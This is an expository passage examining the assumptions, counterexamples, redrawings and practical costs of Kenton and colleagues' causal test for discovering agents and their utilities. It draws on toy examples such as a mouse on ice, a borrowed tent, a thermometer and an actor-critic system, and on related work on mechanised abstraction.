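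Kenton and colleagues conclude that a modeller can trust incentive analysis based on a game graph only if no mechanism edges point into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. This is essentially the extra condition in Theorem 3. The springs fail this condition, as does the recommender when the company fits the click predictor to past users. A separate problem arises if the modeller overlooks an agent, as in Kenton and colleagues' example of a learning system made of an actor and a critic.

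They consider the condition often reasonable, since modellers commonly assume that mechanisms are independent. The assumption is less safe when a system's reward is learned from the people it influences. Developers can then look for the problem without experimenting on users, by checking whether their training data came from people who had already seen the system's recommendations.

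## Checking the assumptions behind the result

Algorithms 1 and 2 turn a set of experiments into a game graph, but the graph can be wrong. In Theorem 1, Kenton and colleagues prove that it is right for any system that meets five assumptions. The theorem supposes that a true game graph exists and that the tester doesn't know it. If the assumptions hold, the graph she gets from the two algorithms has the same arrows, decisions, utilities and agents as the true one:

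$$\mathcal{G}_{\text{model}} = \mathcal{G}_{\text{real}}$$

In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's. A decision connects to a utility of the same agent if a path of arrows leads from one to the other without passing through another of that agent's utilities. Every group contains at least one decision and one utility.
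2. Whatever mechanism interventions the tester makes, every agent maximises its expected utility in every situation it could face, including situations that never arise. Game theorists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium.
3. When several decision rules are equally good, an agent always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order.
4. Only decisions have terminal edges pointing into their mechanisms.
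5. The tester can make any variable follow any deterministic rule, such as copying a parent, inverting it or ignoring it.

The live mouse on the ice meets all five, as long as it always goes the same way when neither direction is better.

### How the proof uses them

Most object-level arrows follow directly from leave-one-out discovery, but an arrow into a decision is harder to find because an agent may see something and ignore it. Suppose a light comes on at one end of the ice, and in exactly half of the rounds that is the end with the cheese. A sensible mouse ignores the light, so the tester sees no response. Assumption 5 lets her impose the rule "go towards the light" on the mouse. The mouse's choice then changes with the light, and she finds the arrow from the light to the choice.

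The proof that the test finds every decision uses the experiment in which each variable on a path from the decision to a utility copies the one before it, until the tester inverts the last step. Assumption 1 guarantees that the path exists, and Assumption 5 lets the tester impose these rules. Under Assumption 2, the agent reverses its choice in response, so Algorithm 1 marks the edge from the utility as terminal. When the tester cuts the decision off from its children, every decision rule is equally good. Under Assumption 3, the agent then sticks to one rule, so the edge stays marked as terminal.

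The same experiment finds every utility. A variable that isn't a utility can affect an agent's utility only through its children. Once the tester cuts the links to those children, the agent has no reason to respond to the variable under Assumptions 2 and 3. Terminal edges therefore connect each decision only to its own agent's utilities. By Assumption 1, each group of variables joined by these edges is a separate agent, so Algorithm 2 colours the graph correctly.

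The proof also has to show that the test never classifies anything else as a decision, but it only cites Assumption 4 for this, so the theorem assumes that there are no false positives. One could defend the assumption as close to a definition, since the informal definition counts as an agent anything that changes its way of choosing because of its effects, and an incoming terminal edge is meant to detect that. But then the theorem gives someone who doubts the definition no reason to accept it.

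The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. The mouse that also likes the warmth of the right-hand square violates Assumption 1, because its only path to the cheese passes through another thing it values. The test still labels its decision and both utilities correctly.

### Finding decisions under weaker conditions

Kenton and colleagues also list weaker conditions, under which the test finds a decision but may produce false positives as well:

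- The tester's variables include the agent's utility, or something on the path to it from the decision.
- The agent cares enough about that variable for its mechanism to affect what the agent does.
- The tester can make mechanism interventions that change which policy is best.
- The agent can respond to those interventions.

These conditions don't require a perfect agent or control over every variable. For the mouse, it would suffice to move the cheese from one side to the other and leave it there long enough. If the conditions hold for every possible decision and the test finds no decisions, the tester can conclude that there are none among her variables. If the test finds one, she still needs Assumption 4 to trust the result.

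Kenton and colleagues do not prove this weaker claim, and their list of conditions seems to be missing one. The superstitious mouse that starts out favouring the right meets all four conditions, but the test still misses its decision. The list also needs to require that the agent stop responding once its choice makes no difference.

### Agents that share a goal

Kenton and colleagues regard Assumption 1 as the most restrictive of the five. It fails, for example, in the assistance game, in which a robot helps a human whose preference it can't see. Each makes two decisions, the human knowing the preference and the robot knowing only what it has seen the human do. All four decisions affect a single utility, which both agents want to be high.

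Kenton and colleagues believe that Algorithm 1 draws the right mechanised graph for this game. But terminal edges run from the shared utility to all four decision rules, so Algorithm 2, which groups variables by terminal edges, merges the human and the robot into one agent. This agent would know the preference when making the human's decisions but not when making the robot's.

They suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might separate the two. An agent has sufficient recall if the mechanism edges among its own decision rules don't form a cycle. For example, suppose a human wants either an apple or a pear and points left or right, and a robot sees her pointing and fetches a fruit. If she points left for an apple, the robot should bring an apple when she points left. If either of them reverses their rule, the other should too, so the edges between the two rules form a cycle.

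Suppose one person does both jobs and remembers which fruit she wants. She can fetch the right fruit no matter how she pointed, so her rule for fetching doesn't depend on her rule for pointing, and there is no cycle. A cycle therefore suggests that what looks like one agent is two.

This would separate the human from the robot in the assistance game, but it wouldn't work for every shared goal. If the human told the robot which fruit she wanted, the cycle would disappear and the test would merge them again. Someone who writes herself a coded note and then forgets what she wanted would count as two agents. The condition also doesn't determine where to make the split, since treating each of the game's four decisions as a separate agent would avoid cycles too.

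The test can also make the opposite mistake. If a mouse crosses one sheet of ice in the morning and another in the evening, with separate cheese on each, no terminal edge connects the two problems, and Algorithm 2 counts the mouse as two agents. Kenton and colleagues accept this result because no experiment could show whether one agent or two made such unrelated decisions.

The later paper *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) avoids the shared-utility problem but does not repair the colouring rule. It defines a utility as a function of the variables, not as a variable in the graph, and tests separately whether each decision rule responds rationally to a given utility. The human's and the robot's rules can both respond to the same utility without merging, and a group counts as one agent only in a coarser description of the system. But the paper's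 definition has no rule for assigning the human's two decisions to the same person.

### An agent whose choice affects only someone else

Assumption 1 also fails if an agent's choice has no path to its own utility. In another example from Kenton and colleagues, a red agent's choice affects a blue agent's utility but not its own, while the blue agent's choice affects the red agent's utility.

For example, Ruth wants to borrow Ben's tent. Borrowing it would add 5 to her utility, whether she returns it wet or dry. Ben gains 1 from lending it if it comes back dry, loses 1 if it comes back wet, and gets 0 if he keeps it. He lends it if he knows that Ruth always returns tents dry, but not if he knows that she returns them wet. So Ruth has a good reason to be someone who returns tents dry.

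The test doesn't detect this reason. When Algorithm 1 examines Ruth's rule, it holds Ben's rule fixed, so drying the tent has no effect on whether she gets to borrow it. Her rule therefore doesn't respond to anything, and Algorithm 2 labels her decision and her utility as chance variables. The test still identifies Ben as an agent, because lending the tent also affects his own utility. If each person's choice affected only the other's utility, the test would identify no agents.

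Kenton and colleagues think that the mechanised graph is accurate even in this case. It shows that Ruth's rule affects Ben's rule, which affects whether she gets the tent. But Assumptions 2 and 3 exclude agents that use this route. Kenton and colleagues leave to future work the questions of which agents learn to influence their utility through their decision rule and how to extend Algorithm 2 to cover them.

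*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes such an agent precisely. It uses Newcomb's problem, in which someone can take either a closed box alone or the closed box and a visible $1,000. A predictor with 99% accuracy has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Someone who considers only the effects of the action itself takes both, because the prediction has already been made.

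Functional decision theory instead recommends choosing the best decision rule, which MacDermott and colleagues express as choosing $\tilde{d}$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U \mid \text{do}(\tilde{D} = \tilde{d})\,]$$

The prediction depends on the person's rule. Under the rule "take one box", they can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Under the rule "take both", they can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Ruth reasons the same way if she dries the tent so that Ben will be willing to lend it.

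MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to face such situations often, because other agents can copy or inspect their code. They use the formula to classify theories of decision-making, not to detect agents. A test for agents like Ruth would have to let Ben's rule change in response to hers. For instance, the tester could make camping unpleasant for Ruth and see whether she starts returning tents wet so that Ben stops lending them. Leave-one-out discovery excludes this experiment because it holds every other mechanism fixed.

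### Mice that don't always maximise

Assumption 2 is hard for a real animal to satisfy. A mouse might go right unless going left would raise its chance of cheese by more than 0.5. On the original ice (p = 0.75), after the cheese is moved from q = 0.9 to q = 0.1, going left raises that chance by only 0.4. The mouse keeps going right, so the tester concludes that it is clockwork. On a dry floor (p = 1), going left after the same move raises the chance by 0.8, and the mouse switches.

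This move reveals the mouse only if p is above 0.8125. On the original ice, no placement of the cheese would reveal it, because even putting the cheese on the left every time makes left better by exactly 0.5. A complete run of Algorithm 1 would include the dry floor and find the decision, but a tester limited to the original ice would miss it.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* can represent agents like this with a rationality relation, which gives the acceptable decision rules for each setting of the other mechanisms. For an agent that settles for a good enough result, these are the rules whose expected utility is within some ε of the best. The threshold mouse always meets this standard with ε = 0.5.

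Jørgensen and colleagues base their definition of an agent on these relations. A decision rule counts as an agent, relative to a utility and a rationality relation, if it is acceptable in every setting. With cheese as the utility and ε = 0.5, the threshold mouse qualifies. The clockwork mouse doesn't, because its result is 1 below the best when the floor is dry and the cheese is always on the left.

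However, the clockwork mouse qualifies as an agent if we give it a constant utility, since any behaviour is optimal when all outcomes have equal utility. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its rule differs between at least two settings. This accommodates imperfect agents, but the tester has to propose both the standard of rationality and the utility, which Algorithm 1 is supposed to find for her.

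Assumption 2 also requires agents to choose well in situations that never arise, which prevents a less obvious error. Suppose the firm in the job market hires everyone, so no worker gains by going to university. If all workers are hard-working, the rule "go to university if lazy" doesn't reduce their average payoff. If half are lazy, it reduces each lazy worker's payoff by 2. A worker who only maximised their average payoff could therefore follow the rule in the first market and drop it in the second. The tester would then find an edge from the workers' temperament to their decision rule, even though a lazy worker's best choice is the same in both markets. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* finds that this edge appears when agents only maximise their average payoff, but not when they must also choose well in situations that never arise.

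### Ties that look like preferences

Algorithm 1 creates ties by design when it cuts variables off from their effects, so it matters how an agent chooses between equally good options. Suppose a mouse wants only cheese. When both directions are equally good, it goes right if that makes it more likely to end up in the right-hand square, and left otherwise.

The tester feeds this mouse in 60% of rounds, wherever it is. It goes right on the original ice and left on the reversed ice, so Algorithm 1 marks the edge from the ice as terminal. If she then always puts the mouse in the same square, or chooses its square by coin toss, it goes left every time. Its rule doesn't respond to changes in where she puts it, so the edge stays marked as terminal. Algorithm 2 therefore labels the mouse's position as a utility, although the mouse wants only the cheese.

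This tie-breaking mouse makes the same choice as the mouse that enjoys the warmth of the right-hand square under all 16 pairs of deterministic rules for X and U, if the warmth-loving mouse goes left whenever it is indifferent. The tester can tell them apart by making the cheese slightly more likely to be on the left. With q = 0.4 on the original ice, going right changes the chance of cheese by 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1, so the tie-breaking mouse goes left. For the warmth-loving mouse, going right is better by 0.5 × (−0.2 + 0.3) = 0.05, so it goes right.

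A mouse with a much weaker liking for warmth would be harder to tell apart from the tie-breaking mouse, and any finite set of experiments would fail to distinguish them if the liking were weak enough. So whether the terminal edge is false depends partly on whether we call such a habit a way of breaking ties or a very slight preference.

Ties can also hide a real decision, as with the mouse that credits its results to the square where it ends up. This mouse breaks Assumption 3 by changing its choice when it has nothing to gain.

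### Experiments the tester can't run

If Assumption 5 fails, the test can miss even a perfectly rational mouse. Suppose the tester can't reduce p or q below 0.6. Going right is then always better, so the mouse never changes direction. The tester finds no mechanism edges and concludes that there is no agent.

Assumption 4 can also fail when the tester's choice of experiments is limited. If spring A is insulated so that heat from spring B reaches it only through the lever, the tester has to clamp B to discover that A isn't a decision. If the only cut she can make is to remove the lever, the edge from $\tilde{B}$ to $\tilde{A}$ meets both conditions for a terminal edge, and the test wrongly identifies A as a decision and B's length as its utility.

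### Independent causal mechanisms

Kenton and colleagues describe Assumption 4 as a weak form of the principle of independent causal mechanisms. The full principle combines the familiar assumption that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged with the assumption that knowing one mechanism gives no information about another. They say the principle played a role in discovering the first exoplanet with water in its atmosphere.

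A live mouse violates both parts. Its decision rule changes when the cheese moves, and the rule also carries information about the cheese. Someone who knows that p = 0.75 and learns that the mouse always goes right can infer that q is at least one half without seeing the cheese. If they had thought every value of q from 0 to 1 equally likely, their average estimate of q would rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

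Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods based on the full principle are suitable only for data from systems without agents. Sociological data and the data that reinforcement learning programs generate during training probably violate the principle. Kenton and colleagues hope that Algorithm 1 can find the mechanism edges that break it, so that researchers know where such methods apply.

Representing utilities as variables can also violate the principle. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine two agents who care about the number of bicycles in the world, one wanting more and the other fewer. If each agent had its own utility variable, the link between the two variables would be logical rather than causal, and their mechanisms wouldn't be independent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore treat utilities as functions and leave them out of the graph.

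*Reasoning about Causality in Games* relaxes the principle only for decision rules. Assumption 4 is weaker, because it allows any mechanism to respond to any other as long as the resulting edge into a non-decision isn't terminal. It permits ordinary heated springs and a recommender whose click predictor depends on how past users reacted to its posts. Theorem 1 can therefore guarantee the correct game graph for that recommender, but an incentive analysis based on the graph could still be wrong.

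## Redrawing the graph to see whether the verdict holds

Even when all five assumptions hold, the labels that Algorithms 1 and 2 assign depend on which variables the tester chose, as Kenton and colleagues point out. If the tester leaves out the true utility but keeps its parents, the algorithms label those parents as utilities. If she leaves out the true decision but keeps its children, they label the children as decisions. The mouse's graph has only three variables, so we can remove each one in turn and see the effect on the labels.

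### Removing variables from the mouse's graph

Without U, the graph is D → X. The cheese is still on the right in 90% of rounds, but the tester no longer moves it or records whether the mouse eats. When she reverses the ice, the mouse goes left, so there is a mechanism edge from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$. This edge failed the first condition for a terminal edge in the full graph, but it meets that condition here because X has no children, which leaves nothing to cut. It also meets the second condition, since a mouse that always ends up in the same square has no reason to change its choice. Algorithm 2 therefore labels X as the utility.

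This mouse is trying to reach the right-hand square, but the tester can no longer use the feeding experiment to find out why. She would get the same graph from the mouse that also likes the square for its warmth.

Without D, the graph is X → U, and the mechanism of X becomes a different object. In the full graph, $\tilde{X}$ describes the ice, with one number for each choice. Once D is gone, X has no parents, so its mechanism is a single number, the overall chance that the mouse ends up on the right:

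$$P(X=1) = \tilde{D}\,p + (1-\tilde{D})(1-p)$$

This number depends on both the ice and the mouse's rule. It is 0.75 when the mouse always goes right ($\tilde{D}$ = 1). If the tester moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the mouse always goes left ($\tilde{D}$ = 0) and the number falls to 0.25. The new $\tilde{X}$ therefore responds to the cheese, unlike the old one. If the tester instead feeds the mouse in a fixed share of rounds wherever it is, changing that share gives the mouse no reason to change direction. So the edge from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{X}$ is terminal, and Algorithm 2 labels X as a decision.

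Without X, the graph is D → U, and $\tilde{U}$ becomes the chance of cheese in each direction, 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left. If the tester swaps these two numbers, the mouse goes left. D is still the decision and U is still the utility. But the tester could have swapped the numbers by moving the cheese or by reversing the ice, and this graph doesn't show which.

| Variables in the graph | Terminal edge | Decision | Utility |
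|---|---|---|---|
| D, X, U | $\tilde{U}$ → $\tilde{D}$ | D | U |
| D, X | $\tilde{X}$ → $\tilde{D}$ | D | X |
| X, U | $\tilde{U}$ → $\tilde{X}$ | X | U |
| D, U | $\tilde{U}$ → $\tilde{D}$ | D | U |

The clockwork mouse gives no mechanism edges in any of these graphs.

Adding a variable can also change how the others are labelled. Suppose the tester adds H, for whether the mouse is still hungry at night, with an arrow from U. She then keeps the mouse well fed at night, whatever it ate on the ice. If the mouse stops caring where the cheese is, the edge from the cheese is no longer terminal, and H replaces U as the utility, because eating was only a means to not being hungry.

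### A thermometer in three drawings

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the same point with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint (B), a factory uses it to build a thermometer (T), and the thermometer's reading is correct or not (C). The arrows are B → T → C.

The first modeller includes all three variables. Suppose the factory starts reading the lengths on blueprints in inches instead of millimetres. To put a mark 50.8 mm above the bulb, the designer now has to write 2 instead of 50.8, so $\tilde{B}$ responds to $\tilde{T}$. If customers switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, the designer has to label the freezing point 32 instead of 0, so $\tilde{B}$ also responds to $\tilde{C}$. Algorithm 2 labels B as the decision and C as the utility, leaving T as a chance variable.

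A second modeller leaves out the blueprint, so $\tilde{T}$ now describes which thermometers the factory produces instead of how it reads blueprints. When customers switch to Fahrenheit, $\tilde{T}$ changes, so T becomes the decision. A third modeller leaves out the correctness of the reading. The designer still adapts the blueprint to get the right kind of thermometer, so T becomes the utility.

T is therefore a chance variable in one graph, a decision in another and a utility in the third. Kenton and colleagues don't consider this a contradiction. Somebody did decide to produce that thermometer, and the designer did aim to get it produced. In all three graphs, though the labels don't show it, the adapting happens in the design process, and a finished thermometer would keep its old scale.

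### An actor and its critic

A different redrawing can change the number of agents. Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues model a single step of such a system with six variables:

- Q is the critic's output, a list with one expected reward for each action.
- A is the action that the actor picks.
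- S is the state that results from the action.
- R is the reward, which depends on the state.
- Y = Q(A) is the critic's score for the chosen action. It is the actor's utility.
- W = −(R − Y)² is the critic's utility, which is highest when the score matches the reward.

We can build the mouse with two actions, right and left. S is the mouse's position, and R is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a coin toss picks the direction in one round in five, so the mouse tries each direction at least 10% of the time.

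If a direction brings cheese with probability m and the critic scores it y, the expected squared error in those rounds is

$$m(1-m) + (m-y)^2$$

This is smallest when y = m, so on the original ice the critic's best scores are 0.70 for right and 0.30 for left. The actor therefore does best by choosing right.

If the tester moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the best scores become 0.30 and 0.70, and the actor turns left. But leave-one-out discovery holds the critic's rule fixed, so the scores stay at 0.70 and 0.30 and the actor keeps going right wherever the cheese is and however the ice behaves. There is therefore no edge from $\tilde{S}$ or $\tilde{R}$ to $\tilde{A}$. Both have edges to $\tilde{Q}$, because the critic changes its scores to match the rewards. Those edges aren't terminal, because the ice and the cheese affect the critic's scores only through their effect on W.

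One terminal edge runs from $\tilde{Y}$ to $\tilde{A}$, because if the tester makes Y the score of the direction the actor didn't pick, the actor does better by picking left. Another runs from $\tilde{W}$ to $\tilde{Q}$, because a critic that gained from errors would give different scores. No terminal edge connects the two pairs, so Algorithm 2 finds two agents, an actor with utility Y and a critic with utility W.

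The coin toss matters because W depends only on the score of the direction taken. If the mouse never went left, any score for left would be equally good for the critic, so that score could stay at 0.20 after the cheese moved. The score for right would drop to 0.30, which is still higher, so the mouse would keep going right.

In 2019, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, privately raised a different drawing as a reason to doubt incentive analysis, one in which the critic is the only agent and the actor's choice is a chance variable. The only path from the decision to the utility is then Q → Y → W, which doesn't pass through S or R, so an analyst would conclude that the system has no instrumental control incentive on the state or the reward. For our mouse, the system would have no incentive to control where the mouse ends up, even though the mouse heads for the cheese and follows when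 the cheese moves.

Kenton and colleagues reply that the graph has the wrong labels, and that their algorithms would have corrected them. The experiment on Y above is enough to show that A is a decision. But correct labels don't give the intuitive answer either, because the actor's path to its utility, A → Y, also misses the state and the reward. Kenton and colleagues say that the single-agent concept of an incentive doesn't apply to a graph with two agents. Somebody would first have to develop one that captures the joint influence of the actor and the critic.

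The paper also gives a coarser graph, A → S → R, which leaves out Q, Y and W. The critic is still running but is no longer in the graph, so the tester doesn't hold it fixed. When she moves the cheese, the critic changes its scores and the mouse turns left, which gives an edge from $\tilde{R}$ to $\tilde{A}$. R now has no children, so the edge is terminal. This is the mouse's original graph with different letters. It has one agent, which wants the reward and therefore has an incentive to control its position.

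| Drawing | Agents | Incentive to control the state, by the single-agent method |
|---|---|---|
| All six variables, correctly labelled | actor and critic | the method doesn't apply |
| All six variables, actor drawn as chance | critic | no |
| A, S and R only | one combined agent | yes |

Leventov also prefers a single agent, for a different reason. He modelled a standard actor-critic algorithm from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, and concluded that the action is a decision and that the critic and the actor's own parameters are part of the mechanism behind it. This fits our example, where the scores carry over from one round to the next and shape the choice, as a decision rule does. However, a tester who puts the critic inside $\tilde{A}$ can't change the critic separately, so she can't find out that the actor is following the critic's scores and not the rewards themselves.

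### When a group counts as one agent

Kenton and colleagues call the coarser graph accurate but don't prove that it is. Jørgensen and colleagues supply a proof, using a definition of when a simple mechanised model faithfully summarises a detailed one. The modeller provides three things:

1. An alignment, which assigns to each variable in the simple model one or more variables in the detailed model. No detailed variable may serve twice, but some may go unused.
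2. Value mappings ($\tau$), which translate the values of the detailed variables into values of the simple ones.
3. Intervention mappings ($\omega$), which translate changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the simple ones.

The simple model is a mechanised abstraction if the order of the steps doesn't matter. The modeller can make a change y in the detailed model and translate the outcome, or translate the change and make it in the simple model. The results must agree for every change that has a translation, and also when there is no change:

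$$P_{\text{detailed},\,y}(\tau(V)) = P_{\text{simple},\,\omega(y)}(V^*)$$

Here V stands for the detailed variables and V* for the simple ones. The abstraction is strong if every possible change to the simple mechanisms corresponds to at least one change in the detailed model. A group of agents then counts as one agent if a variable representing their combined behaviour responds rationally to some utility in the simple model.

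The mouse that likes warmth is an example of what this excludes. Suppose a tester drops the mouse's position from the graph and keeps only D and U. She can make the chance of cheese 0.45 for going right and 0.55 for going left in two ways. If she keeps the original ice and sets q = 0.4, the mouse still goes right for the warmth. If she leaves q at 0.9 and sets p = 0.4375, going right is worse for both cheese and warmth, so the mouse goes left. These are the same change in the simple model, but they have different results, so the model isn't an abstraction. A mouse that wants only cheese goes left both times.

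For the actor-critic system, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the graph with only A, S and R is a strong mechanised abstraction, in which the combined agent always chooses the best response with the reward as its utility. In our example, the critic's scores are the chances of getting cheese in each direction, and the actor picks the direction with the higher score. An agent that wants cheese would compare the same two numbers and pick the same direction, however the tester set the ice and the cheese. But in their model, the critic scores both actions correctly even though the actor takes only one. The squared error alone doesn't guarantee this, as the coin toss showed.

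Agents that share a goal don't always form one agent by this definition. Suppose two mice each choose a lever. They get one piece of cheese if both choose left, two if both choose right, and none if they choose differently. If both are choosing left, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent controlling both mice would always choose right. The two models have different solutions, so the pair doesn't count as one agent. Algorithm 2 would merge them because they share a utility, just as it merges the human and the robot in the assistance game. Jørgensen and colleagues show that such a pair does count as one agent if each chooses assuming the other will adapt to its choice.

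They also measured how closely a group resembles a single agent. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each voted on how much to pollute. They reduced citizens' preferences for pollution, as a tax might, and trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in each country's preferences. They then predicted pollution as if each country were one agent, and compared the errors with those from always predicting the pollution levels under unchanged preferences.

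| How the country decides | Error, treating countries as agents | Error of the simple prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises citizens' total utility, with payments that reward honest reports | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Takes the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Picks one citizen at random to decide | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first rule had to work well, because the citizens' total utility has the same mathematical form that the model assumes for a country. The median vote result is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that a country using it would behave like an agent of that form. The failure with a random citizen might mean that the country isn't an agent, or that the neural network failed to find a good translation.

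### Whether an agent can disappear

Redrawing the graph can change both the labels and the number of agents, but it's less clear whether it can change the answer to whether a system contains any agents at all. Zachary Kenton discussed this in a comment under the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, after a reader asked how many resources the method would need. He suggested reducing the number of variables and thought this would leave the answer unchanged, but said he had no results on it. The paper is more cautious, and says that the level of detail may affect whether the test finds agents.

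The mouse is a counterexample. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side (q = 0.5) and the tester leaves U out of the graph. The mouse has no reason to respond when the tester changes the ice, so the tester finds no agent. If she had included U, she would have tried moving the cheese and found an agent.

This doesn't conflict with Kenton and colleagues' weaker conditions for finding a decision, because position doesn't matter to this mouse when the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. Their expectation therefore needs to be restricted to redrawings that keep a variable the agent cares about.

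Jørgensen and colleagues prove a partial result in the other direction. Suppose a simple model is a strong abstraction, and none of the detailed mechanisms behind one of its variables respond to anything. Suppose also that translating the values of that variable's parents loses no information. Then the variable's rule doesn't respond to anything either, so the variable isn't a non-trivial agent. Under these conditions, a tester can't create a non-trivial agent just by grouping unresponsive mechanisms.

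The condition about parents matters for systems that can see. The frozen policy that walks towards the cheese has a fixed rule for each thing it sees. If the tester merges "cheese on the left" and "cheese on the right" into "cheese in view", the policy seems to go right 90% of the time when it sees cheese. When she moves the cheese, the rate falls to 10%, so a fixed rule looks like an adaptive one. Leaving out what the policy sees would have the same effect, so the proof also seems to require that the simple model keep everything the choice depends on.

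A more basic objection is that the examples so far start with convenient variables. If learning agents are moving around in a video game such as Minecraft, we could describe the game as a grid in which each variable gives the contents of one location. No single location is an agent, because the agents move. A critic might guess that the test would label everything as an agent.

The mouse's graph without D suggests how this could happen. Algorithm 2 labels X as a decision, even though X records whether the mouse is in the right-hand square, which is a fact about a place. On a larger grid, it could label every square that an agent might enter as a decision. Squares that no agent can affect should not get this label, so "everything" is probably too strong. But if a mouse looking for cheese and a rat looking for grain can enter the same squares, those squares will respond to both foods, and Algorithm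 2 will merge the two animals into one agent.

Kenton's expectation would still hold here, since the tester would correctly conclude that the grid contains some agent. But she wouldn't know where it was or whether there were two. The rule that variables should be logically independent excludes some grids of this kind, but it doesn't help her find better variables. She can use abstraction to confirm that "mouse" and "rat" are good summaries of the grid only after somebody has proposed them.

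### What follows from depending on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame. They start from a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does to pursue them. To check for these properties, they say, an observer must first decide where the system ends, which causal variables to use, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation, and the system doesn't settle any of these choices.

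It can be unclear where an agent's boundary lies. If a person is holding a stick, the stick may or may not be part of the agent. It can also be unclear whether a system has a goal. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C has the goal of doing so, just as a rock's goal could be to roll downhill.

Abel and colleagues rely on *Discovering Agents* when they discuss the source of actions, and Jonathan Richens is an author of both papers. They claim that in some cases one plausible choice of variables shows an agent and another rules one out. The thermometer example doesn't establish this, because all three of its graphs contain an agent. The mouse example with q = 0.5 does, if leaving the mouse's meal out of the graph counts as a plausible choice. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical, offer no formal proof, and leave open how to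 choose a frame.

They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong for the causal test. A tester who worries that a system will interfere with its surroundings has good reason to include those surroundings in the graph. Once she has chosen the variables and the interventions, she doesn't control how the system responds. Interventions also settle some of the questions about goals. The broken thermostat's output doesn't change when its effects do, so the test doesn't detect a goal of 20 °C or any other goal.

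A label is incomplete by itself because it depends on the frame. "X is the utility" means that X is the utility among the variables in that graph, so a later modeller who adds the cheese can label X differently without contradicting it. Some drawings are still wrong, though. Christiano's drawing uses the same six variables as the correct one, and an experiment on those variables shows that it is wrong.

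### Redrawings to try

The examples suggest several redrawings that a tester should try before relying on a result:

- Add something that the supposed utility affects, then cut that effect. If the system stops responding, the supposed utility was only a means, like the cheese for a mouse that wants not to be hungry.
- Add something that comes before the supposed decision. The decision may belong to a designer, as it does with the thermometer.
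- Remove a variable in the middle, and produce the same change in more than one way. If the system responds differently, as the mouse that likes warmth does, the missing variable matters to it.
- Divide a single agent into its parts, and combine agents that work together. For a safety analysis, the combined graph is especially important, because the actor and the critic have an influence together that neither seems to want separately.
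- After finding no agent, change the things left out of the graph and repeat the test, for instance by moving the cheese away from q = 0.5.

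## Running the test on real systems, and what to use when it cannot be run

The experiments must be repeated each time the graph is redrawn, so their number matters. Replying to a reader of the forum post, Zachary Kenton estimated a running time of order N² for N variables, though he said he hadn't considered it in great detail. By that estimate, doubling the number of variables would make the test take about four times as long.

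### What a complete run costs

Kenton's estimate counts the pairs of variables that might have an arrow between them, as if the tester could settle each pair in one step. But she can rule out an arrow only after trying every combination of values for all the other variables. If every variable has two possible values, the number of comparisons is

$$N(N-1)\times 2^{N-2}$$

| Variables | Ordered pairs | Settings of the other variables, for each pair | Comparisons |
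|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 16 | 480 |
| 10 | 90 | 256 | 23,040 |
| 20 | 380 | 262,144 | 99,614,720 |

The mouse's graph has only six variables, but two of its mechanisms have more than two settings. Even with only deterministic rules, X can depend on D in four ways and U on X in four ways, so a complete run takes 640 different experiments. With 290 rounds per experiment, enough to measure a probability to within about five percentage points, the run takes 185,600 rounds, or 129 days at one round a minute. The mouse also needs time to learn about each change. Larger graphs need far more experiments, because a variable with four two-valued parents has 65,536 possible deterministic rules.

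The tester can stop testing a pair as soon as she sees a response, so most of the work goes into pairs with no arrow between them. She can reduce the work by assuming, for example, that events in a single round don't change any mechanism. She then needs only the 16 combinations of ice and cheese rules to find out what the mouse's rule responds to. Kenton and colleagues note that faster discovery algorithms exist, but that they usually require stronger assumptions. Using fewer variables also helps, but she may leave out the one that would have revealed the agent.

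Kenton and colleagues think automatic discovery is most promising where experiments are easy to run, as in software simulations. A simulated mouse could run 185,600 rounds quickly. But if the system adapts only through training, every new setting of the ice and cheese requires another training run. Sixteen training runs are practical for a small program but probably not for a large language model.

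### From "any difference" to a threshold

Algorithm 1 draws an arrow if two probability distributions differ at all. The tester has only samples, which nearly always differ even when the distributions are the same. For example, if a mouse is equally likely to go left or right whatever the tester does, the number of times it goes right will differ between two batches of 100 rounds about 94% of the time.

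She therefore needs a threshold. A common one is to accept a difference only if chance would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. For two batches of 100 rounds and a mouse that goes each way about equally often, this means a difference of roughly 14 percentage points. But in a graph of six two-valued variables, each possible arrow gets 16 comparisons. The chance that at least one of them passes by luck is

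$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$$

so she would draw more than half of the arrows that don't exist. To keep the chance of even one false arrow below 5%, she could divide the 5% by all 480 comparisons. The threshold then rises to about 27 points, and she will usually miss a mouse whose rate of going right falls from 70% to 50%.

A stricter threshold for what counts as a response can cause both missed agents and false ones, because a response adds the "terminal" mark in step 3 of Algorithm 1 and removes it in step 4. If the tester ignores small responses, she may overlook something the mouse values, and she may also keep a mark she should have removed and count a heated spring as an agent. She has to decide in advance how small a response must be to count as none.

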